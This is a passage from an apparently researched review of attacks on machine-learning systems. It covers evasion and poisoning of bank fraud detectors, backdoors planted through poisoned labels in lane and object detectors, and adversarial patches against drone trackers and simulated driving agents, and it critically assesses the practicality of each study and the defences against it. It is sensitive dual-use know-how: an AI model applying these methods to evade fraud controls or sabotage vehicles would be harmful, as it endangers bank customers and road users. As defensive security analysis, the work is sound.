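The replay does not model how victims react to a theft. The February file records what each customer really did that month, so a customer who has just lost 50,000 euros in the simulation goes on paying bills as usual and does not phone the bank. This is a serious omission because the planned thefts are much larger than ordinary payments. In *AdvBench*, a 2022–23 master's thesis that reused the same bank's data, Biarese found a median genuine payment of 589 euros in the newer set. The data also contain no account balances, so the replay would let a thief take 75,000 euros from an account that held 3,000.

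The replay also leaves out the analysts' response to the attack. A real investigator who confirmed one fraud would look through the rest of the account and might see several payments to the same new beneficiary. She could then write a rule that blocks that beneficiary for every customer. The replay also keeps the detector for February as it was at the end of January. These simplifications make the attacks look more profitable than they would be in a working bank.

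The labels could bias the results in either direction. Unreported frauds may remain in the supposedly clean data, so detectors trained on it would learn to treat such payments as normal. The synthetic frauds used for training and for the baseline came from the same set of schemes, so the random forest's recall of 96.2% partly measures how well it learned those schemes. Biarese added confirmed frauds to the newer dataset, but they made up only 0.124% of the payments, and most of the frauds in that study were still synthetic. Carminati and colleagues note that banks have more data and retrain their models regularly, so the replay may underestimate how well real detectors perform.

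### Learning from refused payments

The attacker in that experiment has to read the victim's account and obtain a bank's data. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, asked what a card thief could achieve without doing either. Their attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. Each action is a fraudulent card payment, and the program earns one point if the detector lets it through. The program may have some fixed facts about the card. It sets fields such as the amount, but it has no access to the values of the aggregated features.

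Such a program has to make mistakes to learn, and each mistake can get a thief's stolen card blocked. The researchers therefore included early failures when they averaged the success rate over the first 300, 1,000 or 4,000 frauds. They compared the program with mimicry, which draws a payment's fields at random from a statistical model of genuine payments. Unlike the learning program, mimicry needs a sample of genuine transactions.

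The detectors were a random forest and a neural network, each paired with a rule that rejected extreme values. One dataset came from a simulator of customers and payment terminals. Another held about 250,000 real European card payments from September 2013. Anonymisation had removed the meaning of its columns, so the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker could control. They also used artificial clusters of points, with mixed results against random forests. The table shows the simulator tests in which the attacker controlled only the raw fields, and the tests on real data in which the attacker controlled a quarter of the columns and could not see half of the columns.

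| Data and detector | Missed by the model without an attack | Mimicry | First 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, random forest | 18% | 26% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Simulator, neural network | 19% | 33% | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Real cards, random forest | 9% | 34% | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| Real cards, neural network | 10% | 26% | 88% | 94% | 96% |

The simulator is the more informative test because it preserves the difference between fields a thief can set and features the bank computes. In the simulator, the random forest blocked about 2,900 of the program's first 4,000 frauds, and by then the program was doing hardly better than mimicry. The neural network had almost the same recall on ordinary fraud but failed almost at once, blocking about 60 of the first 300 frauds and very few after that.

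A thief would probably struggle to reproduce the neural-network result, because the simulated detector gives an immediate and truthful verdict on every payment and never changes during the 4,000 frauds. At a real bank, a payment that goes through may still lead to a blocked card days later, and by then the attack program would have learned to repeat that payment.

The researchers also balanced their data so that half of the payments were frauds, which may make the attack look weaker than it is. The reported precision and recall imply that the simulator's random forest flagged about 4% of genuine payments. At that rate, a bank with 100,000 payments a day would get more than 4,000 false alerts a day. A bank that could review only 1,000 alerts a day would have to set a more lenient threshold, and more frauds would pass with or without an attack.

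### Methods borrowed from image recognition

Many attacks on image classifiers use the gradient of a neural network, which shows how a small change in each input would alter the output. The attacker can then change the inputs in the most effective direction. A random forest has no useful gradient, because its output changes only in jumps, when an input crosses a split in one of the trees. To use these methods against a random forest, an attacker has to compute the changes on a neural network and hope that they also work on the forest.

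Carminati and colleagues tested evasion by an insider who can write aggregated features directly into the bank's system. With two of the three attack methods, the neural network misclassified more than 98% of the altered frauds, but the random forest misclassified only 16%. The third method was less effective against both models. These results required large changes to the features, and an outside fraudster would also have to find real payments that produced the altered values. *Foe for Fraud*, a 2025 study of card data, reports more success, finding that samples made with gradients remained effective against models that don't use gradients.

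Transfer rates are easy to misread. Dyrmishi and colleagues' review defines the rate using only examples that have already fooled the surrogate model. If 10 of 1,000 frauds fool the surrogate and 9 of those also fool the bank's model, the transfer rate is 90%, even though only 9 of the original 1,000 frauds are usable.

A similar problem affects Biarese's comparison of nine attack methods, because its totals mix evasion with poisoning. Biarese ran the methods for eight simulated weeks against five kinds of detector, which retrained every two weeks on the payments they had accepted, including successful frauds. The methods could change only the amount and time of a payment. Four use gradients, and the other five are decision-based, meaning that they work from the surrogate's output. Biarese adapted five of the nine to bank payments and took the other four from earlier work for comparison.

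In the black-box tests against a random forest, the most cautious attacker stole between 2.2 and 3.0 million euros from customers with decision-based methods and between 0.07 and 1.4 million with gradient-based ones. The gradient-based methods had a higher evasion rate, 100% against 87% to 94%, but brought in less money because the attacker submitted much less fraud with them.

Much of this difference may come from the surrogate models rather than the use of gradients. The gradient-based methods needed a neural network as their surrogate, whereas the decision-based ones used XGBoost. According to Biarese, the neural network wrongly flagged genuine payments more than 13 times as often as XGBoost, and the attacker was using a strict threshold, so this surrogate rejected many frauds that the bank would have passed. When the attacker knew the target's features, the gradient-based methods overtook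 the others against the neural-network detector. But the attacker also used a more lenient threshold in those tests, so the cause is again hard to identify.

The same study contradicts the earlier ranking of detectors. Black-box attacks caused losses of at most 233,434 euros against its neural network, but up to 3.8 million against its random forest. In both the 2020 replay and the reinforcement-learning study, the random forest was more robust than the neural network. Maniscalchi (2023), who built a benchmark called FraudBench, found that a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin, did best over the long term in two of three attack scenarios. A detector can also resist attacks by flagging more payments overall, so a ranking is only useful if the false-alarm rates are comparable. The 2020 replay ensured this by letting every detector flag the same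 share of payments, 1%.

### Gangs and connected accounts

All of these detectors assess a payment by its own fields and by past transactions. A graph neural network also uses links between related people or records. It represents each person or record as a node and classifies it partly by its neighbours. This could help expose a gang whose accounts have something in common, but the links also give the gang something new to manipulate.

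*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes an attack called MonTi, in which a gang adds nodes and connects them so that the detector classifies the gang's existing fraudulent nodes as benign. The paper argues that adding nodes is more feasible than altering the existing graph. Fraud detectors are harder to attack than ordinary graph networks because their designers expect fraudulent nodes to have many links to honest ones. Earlier attacks added nodes one at a time and fixed the graph's structure at each step, whereas MonTi generates all the nodes at once so that it can coordinate them against a whole group of targets.

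How practical this is for bank fraud depends on what a node represents. A gang can easily open many accounts on a website that asks only for an email address. At a bank, each new account may require an identity check, and the gang would also need a believable history of payments between its accounts. Estimates of the attacker's costs should include the expense of meeting these requirements, as well as the price of stolen cards.

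### Training a detector on attacked payments

Dyrmishi and colleagues list eight considerations for judging attacks on tabular models: success, efficiency, transfer, feasibility, preservation of meaning, plausibility, awareness of defences and suitability of the data. The replays above are weakest on awareness of defences, since they mostly attack models that nobody has tried to harden.

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) tested such a defence in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*. Most of them worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. In adversarial training, the developer attacks a model while it is learning and adds the altered frauds to its training data, still labelled as frauds. For payments, the developer must also update each altered record's aggregated features. This is easy for some changes. For example, if a card has spent 1,200 euros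 in the past hour and the attack lowers the current payment from 100 to 50, the new sum is 1,150. Changing the time of a payment is harder to account for, because different past payments may then fall within the hour. The researchers used auxiliary models to estimate such effects and dropped the features that those models predicted poorly. Dropping them did not noticeably weaken the detector.

The data came from a payment-processing network and included about 34 million online card transactions, 1.2% of them fraudulent. Experts had designed the features for a production system. Before any attack, the baseline model caught 58% of frauds while flagging 1% of genuine payments. The best models trained on synthetic frauds had far higher recall.

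The researchers interviewed fraud experts and gave each kind of change a cost, scaled so that making every change to the fullest extent costs 100. Disguising the network connection costs 3, while switching to a new card costs 49. Even a random search, with 500 tries for each fraud, succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the attacker's budget. Replacing the card was among the most effective changes because it wipes out the history behind many aggregated features. Thieves with several stolen cards can already do this without machine learning.

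Under moderate attacks, the unprotected model lost about 30% of its performance, measured by how well it caught fraud while flagging at most 1% of genuine payments. Under the most aggressive attacks, it did no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage, but the models trained this way scored 4% to 7% worse than the baseline on data without attacks.

The value of hardening depends on how many frauds come from people who adapt to the detector. Suppose that the percentages translate directly into fraud caught, so that hardening catches an extra 30% of adapted frauds and misses an extra 4% to 7% of the rest. The bank then catches more fraud overall only if adapted frauds make up more than about 12% to 19% of the total. If the attacks are aggressive enough to make the unprotected model useless, a smaller share would justify hardening. Below the break-even point, the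 bank would miss more ordinary fraud in order to stop a threat it rarely meets, as Lunghi and colleagues warned in 2023.

The protection also depends on the list of changes used in training. Melo and colleagues tested the hardened models with the same kinds of change they were trained on, but at different budgets. A model trained only on low-budget changes resisted those best, while training at higher budgets protected against a wider range. None of the models was trained against a gang that adds connected accounts, or against a thief who spreads a plan over several payments and stops when one is refused.

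## Poisoning experiments on fraud detectors and perception models

A bank that regularly retrains its fraud detector partly trains it on its past mistakes. If a fraudulent payment scores below the decision threshold and nobody reports it, the bank labels it genuine. At the next retraining, the model learns from it as an example of normal use, which may shift the decision boundary far enough for similar or larger frauds to pass. The attacker doesn't alter the training data directly, but his first frauds have to evade the detector and stay mislabeled until the bank retrains.

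A missed fraud also changes the victim's payment history, which can affect risk scores even before the model is retrained. Suppose a thief sends 400 euros from a customer's account to a beneficiary she has never paid. The new beneficiary raises the risk score, but the payment passes. When he sends 700 euros to the same account a week later, the beneficiary is no longer new and the customer's average payment may have gone up. The model's parameters haven't changed, but the aggregated features look less suspicious. A poisoning experiment therefore needs to measure separately how much the thief gains from retraining and how much from the altered history.

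### Eight weeks of growing thefts

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated a poisoning attack on fraud detectors using transfers from an Italian bank. They believe theirs is the first study of poisoning against fraud detectors. Their main dataset held 475,767 transfers from October 2014 to February 2015. About 1% were frauds, and the researchers had invented most of these.

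In each run, the thief had access to the accounts of 30 customers for eight weeks. As in the 2020 evasion replay, he trained a surrogate model on older transfers from the same bank. He submitted only the frauds that the surrogate classified as legitimate, about one in ten of those he considered. If the bank's detector flagged a payment, the bank froze that customer's account and the thief could steal nothing more from it. He kept stealing from the others and tried for larger amounts after each retraining. There were three types of thief, who raised their amounts quickly (greedy), slowly (conservative) or at a rate in between.

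The bank retrained its model every week or every two weeks. The grey-box thief knew this schedule and the features, while the black-box thief knew neither. The table gives averages over three runs for the greedy thief, with retraining every two weeks. The last column shows the black-box losses after the researchers added their countermeasure.

| Detector | Stolen, black-box | Victims with a detected fraud, black-box | Stolen, white-box | Stolen, black-box, with countermeasure |
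|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €62,549 | 84% | €279,612 | €54,517 |
| Random forest | €65,107 | 91% | €347,093 | €4,330 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | 70% | €871,092 | €36,243 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | 71% | €468,046 | €0 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | 60% | €488,120 | €151,071 |
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | 57% | €1,029,231 | €30,637 |

Knowing the features and the schedule brought no consistent benefit, except against the random forest. Greedy thieves usually earned more than cautious ones.

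These detectors flagged between 4.4% and 9.4% of genuine payments, far more than a bank's investigators could review. Paladini and colleagues treat this as the hardest case for the attacker, and more of the thefts would go undetected if the threshold were set to flag a realistic number of payments.

### How much of the loss came from retraining

The thief added very little to the training data. In the black-box and grey-box runs without the countermeasure, frauds that had passed as genuine made up between 0.012% and 0.024% of all transactions, or roughly 55 to 114. It's doubtful that so few could move a model trained on nearly half a million transactions very far, although the bank gave recent transactions more weight, and frauds are scarce enough for a hundred mislabelled ones to matter near the model's decision boundary. Lunghi and colleagues raised the same objection to poisoning in general.

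The weekly sum stolen rose by an average of 21% to 128% in those runs, but the thief's plan called for rising amounts anyway. Some of the growth could also have come from the altered payment histories. The bank retrained in every run, so the experiment can't separate the effect of retraining from these other causes.

Retraining weekly or every two weeks gave similar results, except when a white-box attacker targeted the neural network. That attacker stole between 728,843 and 913,697 euros with weekly retraining, almost double the sum with retraining every two weeks. This is the clearest sign that retraining itself helped the attacker, although the weekly schedule also gave more chances to raise the fraudulent amounts.

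### If the victims complain

In the simulation, only the detector can protect a customer, which Paladini and colleagues consider realistic because bank staff usually review only flagged transactions. This leaves out customers who notice the theft on their own statements. The greedy thief took an average of about 11,700 euros per victim from customers protected by the support vector machine, about 20 times the bank's median genuine payment. Unless malware hid the transfers, many of these customers would surely have phoned the bank within two months.

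None of the experiments varies this assumption, but a rough calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose that thefts from an account double every week until the victim notices, and that the chance of noticing is the same each week. The victim then complains, which stops the thefts from that account and corrects the labels on all its earlier frauds.

| Weekly chance of noticing | Victims still unaware after two weeks | Victims still unaware after eight weeks | Thief's total, compared with no complaints |
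|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% | 43% | 54% |
| 30% | 49% | 6% | 13% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.4% | 3% |

The losses fall quickly because the amount stolen doubles each week, so the thief takes three quarters of the money in the last two weeks. He can probably get some wrong labels into one retraining even if customers are fairly alert, but to keep exploiting the retrained model for two months, he needs victims who hardly look at their accounts. The reported losses therefore depend heavily on victims staying silent.

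In the card system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, it took a week to ten days before a large majority of compromised cards were out of action. If transfers followed a similar pattern, the bank would correct many labels before each two-weekly retraining, but frauds from the last few days would still be labelled genuine. The bank could leave the most recent payments out of the training data until complaints have had time to arrive, but its model would then adapt more slowly to changes in customers' habits. Each complaint also gives the bank a correctly labelled example of a fraud that its detector missed, so a discovered attack can make the next model stronger.

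### A countermeasure that works mainly at the start

Paladini and colleagues tested a form of adversarial training. The bank takes random genuine payments and changes details that a thief would struggle to copy, such as the beneficiary and the connection, but keeps the amount and time the same. It then labels as fraud the altered payments that a preliminary model would have passed, and trains on them.

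The countermeasure cut losses from black-box and grey-box attacks by up to 100%, but only XGBoost and the random forest achieved a 100% reduction. The active-learning system benefited least, and its losses rose by 31.89% in one black-box test. The paper's introduction mistakenly reports this increase as the smallest reduction. Against a white-box attacker who also knew about the countermeasure, losses fell by 18% to 84%.

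False alarms rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. A detector that used to flag 5,000 genuine payments a day would flag about 5,700 to 9,100.

Most of the benefit came from blocking the first theft from each account. Once a thief had succeeded with that theft, the hardened models were not much better at stopping him. With the support vector machine, the total stolen by the greedy black-box thief fell by 91%, but the average weekly growth in his thefts roughly doubled, from 105% to 204%. The result supports the countermeasure as a defence against evasion more than against poisoning. Filtering abnormal records out of the training data did not consistently help, because the thief had designed his payments to resemble the customer's own.

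### Attackers who can get the label they want

An online shop has a different weakness, because customers can influence how their orders are labeled. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes a shop that counts an order as legitimate if the customer pays and as fraudulent if he doesn't. An attacker can therefore create examples of either kind, or change a label by paying late. He doesn't need a victim, and if he has really paid for an order, nobody will correct its label.

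The experimenters generated a small dataset and trained two simple models on it, a linear regression and a support vector machine. Adding 100 records computed to make the models worse in general cut accuracy from 91.5% to 56% for linear regression, not much better than chance, and from 95% to 81.5% for the support vector machine. Causing particular errors the attacker chose took only 21 records for linear regression and 12 for the support vector machine.

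These numbers are weak evidence of how the attack would work against a real shop. Help Net Security does not give the size of the dataset, so the poisoned share is unknown, and a dozen records would have far less effect among millions of orders. The attacker also needed to know a good deal about the model and its data. The idea of buying labels seems more important than the figures, and its cost is easy to estimate because the attacker has to pay for the orders.

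Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) provide related evidence from malware detection in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. They studied classifiers that a security company retrains on unusual files. A second model, the drift detector, selects the files that differ most from the earlier training data. Analysts label these correctly and add them to the training set. The attacker uploads harmless files that contain a hidden marker, hoping that the retrained classifier will associate the marker with harmless software and later pass malware that contains it.

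The drift detector complicates this plan because the harmless files must look unusual enough for the company to train on them, while the later malware must look ordinary enough to avoid inspection. Yang and colleagues found that some attacks that worked against the classifier did not work well against the drift detector. They also assumed, in the attacker's favour, that he knows 10% of the original training data and supplies every file added at retraining.

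A fraudster would face a similar problem at a bank that asks analysts to label its most unusual payments. But the fraudster would need accounts, money and a plausible reason for each payment, while anyone can upload files to a public malware platform at almost no cost.

### Three ways into a vision model

An attacker would most plausibly poison a carmaker's vision model through its suppliers. He could contribute altered pictures to a public image set that a developer may train on. This needs no inside access, but he can't be sure who will use the set or whether they will keep his pictures. A dishonest employee at a company that labels images for carmakers could alter both pictures and labels, and would probably know which carmaker they were for. A developer may also download and adapt a pretrained model. Its supplier controlled the whole training process and could have built in a backdoor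 without leaving any poisoned pictures for the developer to find.

### Backdoors in lane detection

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker poisons the training data through the labelling process. A lane detector finds the lane markings in a camera image so that the car can follow them. The backdoor's trigger was a pair of traffic cones in an arrangement the researchers had not seen in common road datasets. Cones look natural on a road, and the unusual arrangement keeps the backdoor from activating by accident during testing.

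The researchers took a training set of 3,626 images, inserted the cones into between 20 and 100 of them, and redrew the lane markings in the labels to lead the wrong way. They measured success as the angle between the correct direction of travel and the one the model predicted. Without poisoning, the average error on 50 test images with cones was between 0.8 and 3.1 degrees, depending on the model. It rose to between 16 and 25 degrees with 20 poisoned images (0.6% of the training set), and was between 21 and 25 degrees with 100 (2.8%). Five times as many poisoned images therefore made little difference to most models, and none became noticeably worse on images without cones. An error of 20 degrees would move a car about 3.5 metres sideways over the next 10 metres, roughly the width of a lane.

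Someone who checks the labels could notice that they are wrong. In a second version of the attack, the full-size image matches its label and shows no cones. The wrong lanes and the cones appear only after the training software shrinks the image to the size the model needs. This version caused average errors of 21 to 35 degrees. The attacker has to know or guess which shrinking method the developer uses, though only a few are common. A developer could see the problem by inspecting the resized images, but Han and colleagues point out that resizing usually happens inside the training software, where people rarely look.

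The researchers also put poisoned models on two real vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle. Near the cones, the small vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and drove into the trees at the roadside. This shows that poisoning can make the whole driving system fail, but Han and colleagues present the road tests as examples, without a success rate, so the tests don't show how often it would happen. No one tested whether a labelling firm could get the poisoned images past a carmaker's checks.

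Later work paid more attention to road conditions. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) introduced an attack meant to withstand changes in viewpoint, weather and light. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to blend mud or a cone into the training images. They assumed a much stronger attacker, who has the original training set and knows which model the victim will use, and they poisoned 10% of the images.

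In digital tests with the mud trigger, average success rates were 67% to 76% on a dataset of mostly urban scenes and 81% to 95% on highway images. The researchers then photographed real cones on four closed roads, by day and by night. On 100 such photos the success rate was 57%, falling to 45% to 49% when they added artificial rain, blur or obstructions.

The paper defines this rate as the share of lane points that the model places where the attacker wants them. The 57% figure doesn't measure how often a car would leave its lane, and no car drove in this test. The rate is also hard to compare with the 2022 results, because Han and colleagues measured angles. Still, the drop between digital and real triggers is a reason to discount high success rates that come only from edited pictures.

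Liao and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor. Retraining a poisoned model on clean images for 50 rounds reduced the attack's success rate only from 74% to 64%, so a developer who adapts a downloaded model with their own clean images may not get rid of a backdoor. Removing 400 of the 512 units in the model's last convolutional layer cut the success rate to 16%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary images from 74% to 21%. A general-purpose vision-language model, prompted to spot anything odd, flagged 6% of the pictures with cones and 3% of those with mud.

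### Object detectors, and the step to drones

An attacker can cause more kinds of error in an object detector than in a lane detector, such as making a person vanish or appear as something else. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier attacks of this kind for relying on unrealistic assumptions and lacking physical tests. Their own attack adds a penalty during training whenever the model recognises an object that carries the trigger. They report that it carried over from digital to physical triggers better than earlier methods. Because the attack changes the training objective, it requires control of the training process, so a supplier of pretrained models could carry it out but someone who only contributes images could not.

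The trigger in *DETOUR* (2026) is an ordinary mug, which the researchers photographed from several angles and inserted into training images at different sizes and positions. A mug wouldn't look suspicious, but it is so common that a tester might put one in front of the camera by chance and discover the backdoor. *CIS-BA* (2025) instead uses the way objects appear together as the trigger, and reports success rates above 98% with one trigger and above 95% with several. These rates can't be compared directly with the 57% for real cones because the tasks and measures differ too much.

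*Towards backdoor attacks against LiDAR object detection* (2022) describes a backdoor in a lidar object detector. This attack also uses common objects as triggers and a small number of poisoned samples. Adding lidar as a second sensor would therefore not automatically prevent backdoor attacks.

Applying these results to drones takes some extrapolation. If a person is 200 pixels tall in the image at 10 metres, a mug in his hand is only about 12 pixels tall, and about 6 at 20 metres, so an attack on a drone would need a larger trigger. A drone that follows one chosen person relies on template matching, so a backdoor that makes a detector miss people would not necessarily make the drone lose its target.

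### Access, cost and traces

| Experiment | What the attacker needs | Poisoned data | Who sets the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paladini and colleagues | Control of victims' accounts and an older bank dataset | 0.012% to 0.024% of transactions | The bank |
| Help Net Security | A way to place orders, and knowledge of the model and data | 12 to 100 records | The attacker, by paying or not |
| Yang and colleagues | A shared file platform and 10% of the training data | Every file added at retraining | Analysts |
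| Han and colleagues, with altered labels | Access through a data supplier or labelling firm | 0.6% to 2.8% of images | The attacker |
| Liao and colleagues | The training set and knowledge of the model | 10% of images | The attacker |

The bank thief needs no access to the training data, and each payment that poisons the model also earns him stolen money, even if retraining turns out not to help him. Poisoning therefore takes little extra effort for someone already committing this kind of fraud. A vision attacker earns nothing from the poisoned images. He has to get them through a supplier, wait for the carmaker to train and release the model, and then place the trigger in front of a car that runs it. That hardly seems worthwhile for an ordinary criminal, though a state that wanted to sabotage vehicles might have the patience.

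In the bank simulation and the lane-detection experiments, the researchers trained and poisoned the models themselves. None of these results is a confirmed poisoning attack on a bank's working detector or a vehicle on sale.

A real poisoning attack would probably be easier to recognise at a bank than in a car. Some of the victims would eventually complain, and the bank could check whether it had trained on their stolen payments as genuine ones. A backdoor in a car's perception model produces no such evidence until somebody uses it, and even then investigators would find an ordinary object beside the road and a model that passes its usual tests.

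## Simulated and laboratory attacks on drone and vehicle perception

Researchers have tested evasion attacks on drone and vehicle perception using stored video, small drones in a laboratory, driving simulators, and real vehicles at closed sites. Tests that include more of the system give other components more chances to correct the model's error.

### Altered pixels in recorded video

In *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked trackers designed for drones with little computing power. These trackers save computation by skipping parts of the neural network when the image is easy. At several points, a small gate computes a score, and the next block of the network runs only if the score exceeds a threshold. A tiny change to the image can push the score across the threshold and change whether the next block runs.

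The paper proves that an arbitrarily small change in the input can make the output jump at such a threshold. The proof applies only to inputs right at a threshold and doesn't establish how many real images lie close to one. The measurements are more informative. The attack flipped only about 5% of the gate decisions in the early blocks but about 90% in the deepest ones, because each flipped gate disturbed the input to later gates.

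The researchers trained a second network to add noise to each frame, changing no pixel by more than 2.5% of its range. They ran the trackers on six collections of recorded drone footage. For a tracker called AVTrack, precision (the share of frames in which the predicted centre is close to the true one) fell from 80–86% to 12–18%. Random noise lowered it by less than six percentage points. LGTrack, which has fewer gates to flip, kept a precision of 33–50%.

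To find out how much of the damage came from the gates, the researchers ran altered images through the network's original path and original images through the altered path. The table shows AVTrack's success score on one dataset. This score measures how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones.

| | Original path | Altered path |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 65.0 | 37.0 |
| Altered image | 50.4 | 8.2 |

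Liang and colleagues conclude that the altered path is the main cause, since restoring the original path recovers about three quarters of the lost score. Restoring the original image while keeping the altered path recovers about half, so the two effects reinforce each other. A drone maker could remove the gates, but this would require more computing, and an attacker could optimise the noise for the full network instead.

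The attack changes each frame after the camera records it and before the tracker processes it. Liang and colleagues don't explain how an attacker would get access to the frames at that point. He would have to run software on the drone or intercept the link between its camera and tracker, and generate noise fast enough to keep up with the video. He would also need a copy of the tracker, because noise made for one tracker worked less well on the others. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, consider attacks on individual pixels infeasible for a real-world attacker for this reason.

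With that much access, an attacker would hardly need subtle noise except to hide the sabotage from an operator watching the video. So the experiment is better evidence that these trackers are fragile than that the attack is practical. Recorded footage also can't show whether the drone would then stop, drift away or fly into the person it is following.

### Patches carried by another drone

Hanfeld and colleagues proposed influencing the victim's camera from outside by mounting a printed patch on a second drone that flies in front of it. A person on the ground can also carry a pattern, such as the umbrella in heise online's *FlyTrap disables autonomous targeting drones with an umbrella*, but a drone can keep moving the pattern to wherever it is most effective.

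The target was PULP-Frontnet, a small, publicly available neural network that runs on the Crazyflie, a miniature drone. It estimates a person's position and orientation relative to the drone, which then moves to keep the person in the centre of its view. An attacker who controls the estimate can therefore influence where the drone flies. The researchers assumed a white-box attacker.

In their first study, Hanfeld and colleagues inserted patches digitally into stored images, without flying a drone, and measured how far the network's estimate was from the position the attacker wanted. One patch could produce up to about four different false positions, depending on where it appeared in the image. The unoptimised starting patch, a photograph of a person, also shifted the estimates when it appeared in the right place, so some of the effect may come from showing a picture of a person to a network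 that locates people.

Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, then flew the attack indoors with two real drones. The attacker tried to move the victim along a smooth curve that spanned one metre from side to side. The researchers measured the victim's average distance from that curve in three arrangements:

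| Present with the victim drone | Mean distance from the attacker's path | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| Attacker only | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| Attacker and person | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

With no attacker present, the victim was already only 0.57 metres from the curve on average, because the curve covered such a small area. The attacker alone reduced this distance by only 10 centimetres. The lowest figure, 0.34 metres, comes from the flight with a person in view, which should have been the hardest for the attacker. Hanfeld and colleagues explain that the person distracted the victim in the second half of that flight and happened to walk a route that brought the victim closer to the attacker's curve. The low figure is therefore partly due to the person's route.

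The flights show that a printed patch can draw a real drone away from the person it is following. They are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that an attacker could gain "full control". None of the three arrangements included an attacker drone carrying a blank board or an ordinary photograph, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the optimised pattern.

The attack also had practical problems. The patch caused so much drag that the attacking drone couldn't move quickly. The attacker's software needed to know the victim's position and orientation throughout the flight, which is much easier to arrange in a laboratory than outdoors. The Crazyflie runs a compressed copy of PULP-Frontnet with less precise parameters. With one optimisation method, patches computed for the uncompressed network had four times the error of patches computed for the compressed copy, although with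 the two best methods the difference was small. An attacker who downloads the public model but doesn't know how the manufacturer compressed it might therefore get a much weaker attack.

### How a detector's errors can disappear

A car's software does much more with a detection than the Crazyflie does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues that tested attacks in a full driving system with tracking, planning and control. In that study, attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection in one component could still fail to affect the vehicle.

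Tracking can compensate for many detection errors because it stores objects between frames. In a hypothetical example, a stop sign is in view for 60 frames, or two seconds at 30 frames a second, and an attack makes the detector miss it in 70% of them. The tracker deletes an object only after 30 consecutive misses. If misses are independent between frames, the chance of 30 in a row is about 0.02%, so the car almost always keeps the sign in its records. If the tracker deleted objects after only 10 consecutive misses, the chance of losing the sign would be about 39%.

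However, the misses may not be independent. A patch that works only at certain distances might cause all 42 misses in a row, enough to delete the sign even with the longer memory. Readers therefore can't predict what the car will do from a detector's overall miss rate unless the study also reports how the misses are distributed over time.

Planning and control reduce the effect further. A car doesn't have to start braking until it reaches its braking distance from the stopping point, so a few correct detections before then may be enough. False detections also have to persist to have much effect, because a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared for a single frame loses only about 0.6 kilometres an hour.

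### Steering errors that the rest of the car overruled

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, traced this process in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving. They attacked TCP, NEAT and Rails, three complete driving agents entered in a public competition called the CARLA Leaderboard. Each agent turns camera images and other inputs into steering, throttle and brake commands. The attacker knew the parameters of each agent's vision model but nothing about its other components, and could place one fixed patch in the scene but could not alter the GPS readings.

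Patches designed to stop the car succeeded against all three agents. Three repetitions with TCP gave the same result. A patch of random noise did not stop the car, and neither did a patch optimised without accounting for how colours and resolution change between the original pattern and the simulated camera image.

Patches designed to steer the car out of its lane or past a turn failed at first against the driving agents TCP and NEAT, even though they changed the vision model's output as intended. Both agents predict a series of points for the car to follow. If these lead too far from the next GPS target on the route, a rule discards the predicted direction and steers towards the GPS target instead. On a straight road, the patch made TCP's model predict a left turn, but the car didn't turn.

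To check that the rule was responsible, the researchers bypassed the model and set its predicted direction to a constant left turn. Even then, neither car left its lane. When they disabled TCP's rules, the patch succeeded. The patch still failed against NEAT, probably because of its PID controller, which converts the planned path into steering and throttle commands by continually correcting the difference between planned and actual movement. A constant false direction did get through NEAT's controller once the rules were off, so the controller seems able to correct the weaker error from the patch but not every error.

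A GPS route conflicts with a false turn but doesn't show whether a pedestrian or other obstacle is in the way, which is probably why the stopping attacks were easier. A second sensor such as lidar might have contradicted them, but Wong and colleagues chose three agents that rely on cameras and have no lidar.

### Pedestrians who keep pace with the car

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tested whether people could stop a simulated car by wearing a pattern that the car's software mistakes for a stop sign. Without access to the driving agent's models, they computed the pattern on a surrogate, a widely used object detector, and disguised it as a flower. They did, however, copy the agent's camera settings when collecting 1,517 simulated images, 1,213 for training and 304 for validation.

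The pattern stopped the car when it replaced the picture on a real stop sign, and again when the researchers enlarged a pedestrian until the shirt was as big as a sign. On a normal-sized shirt, it failed in all ten runs. The researchers then split the pattern between two pedestrians, positioned so that the halves lined up from the camera's viewpoint. This never worked while the pair stood still. When they walked at about the car's speed and stayed in its view, the car came to a full stop in up to half of the runs.

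These numbers are small, so the single pedestrian's ten failures don't rule out an occasional success. An attack that worked a quarter of the time would fail ten times in a row in about 6% of such experiments. The moving attack needs a car slow enough to walk beside and two people who can keep the right formation relative to the camera without seeing its view. All the collected images were taken at noon in clear weather.

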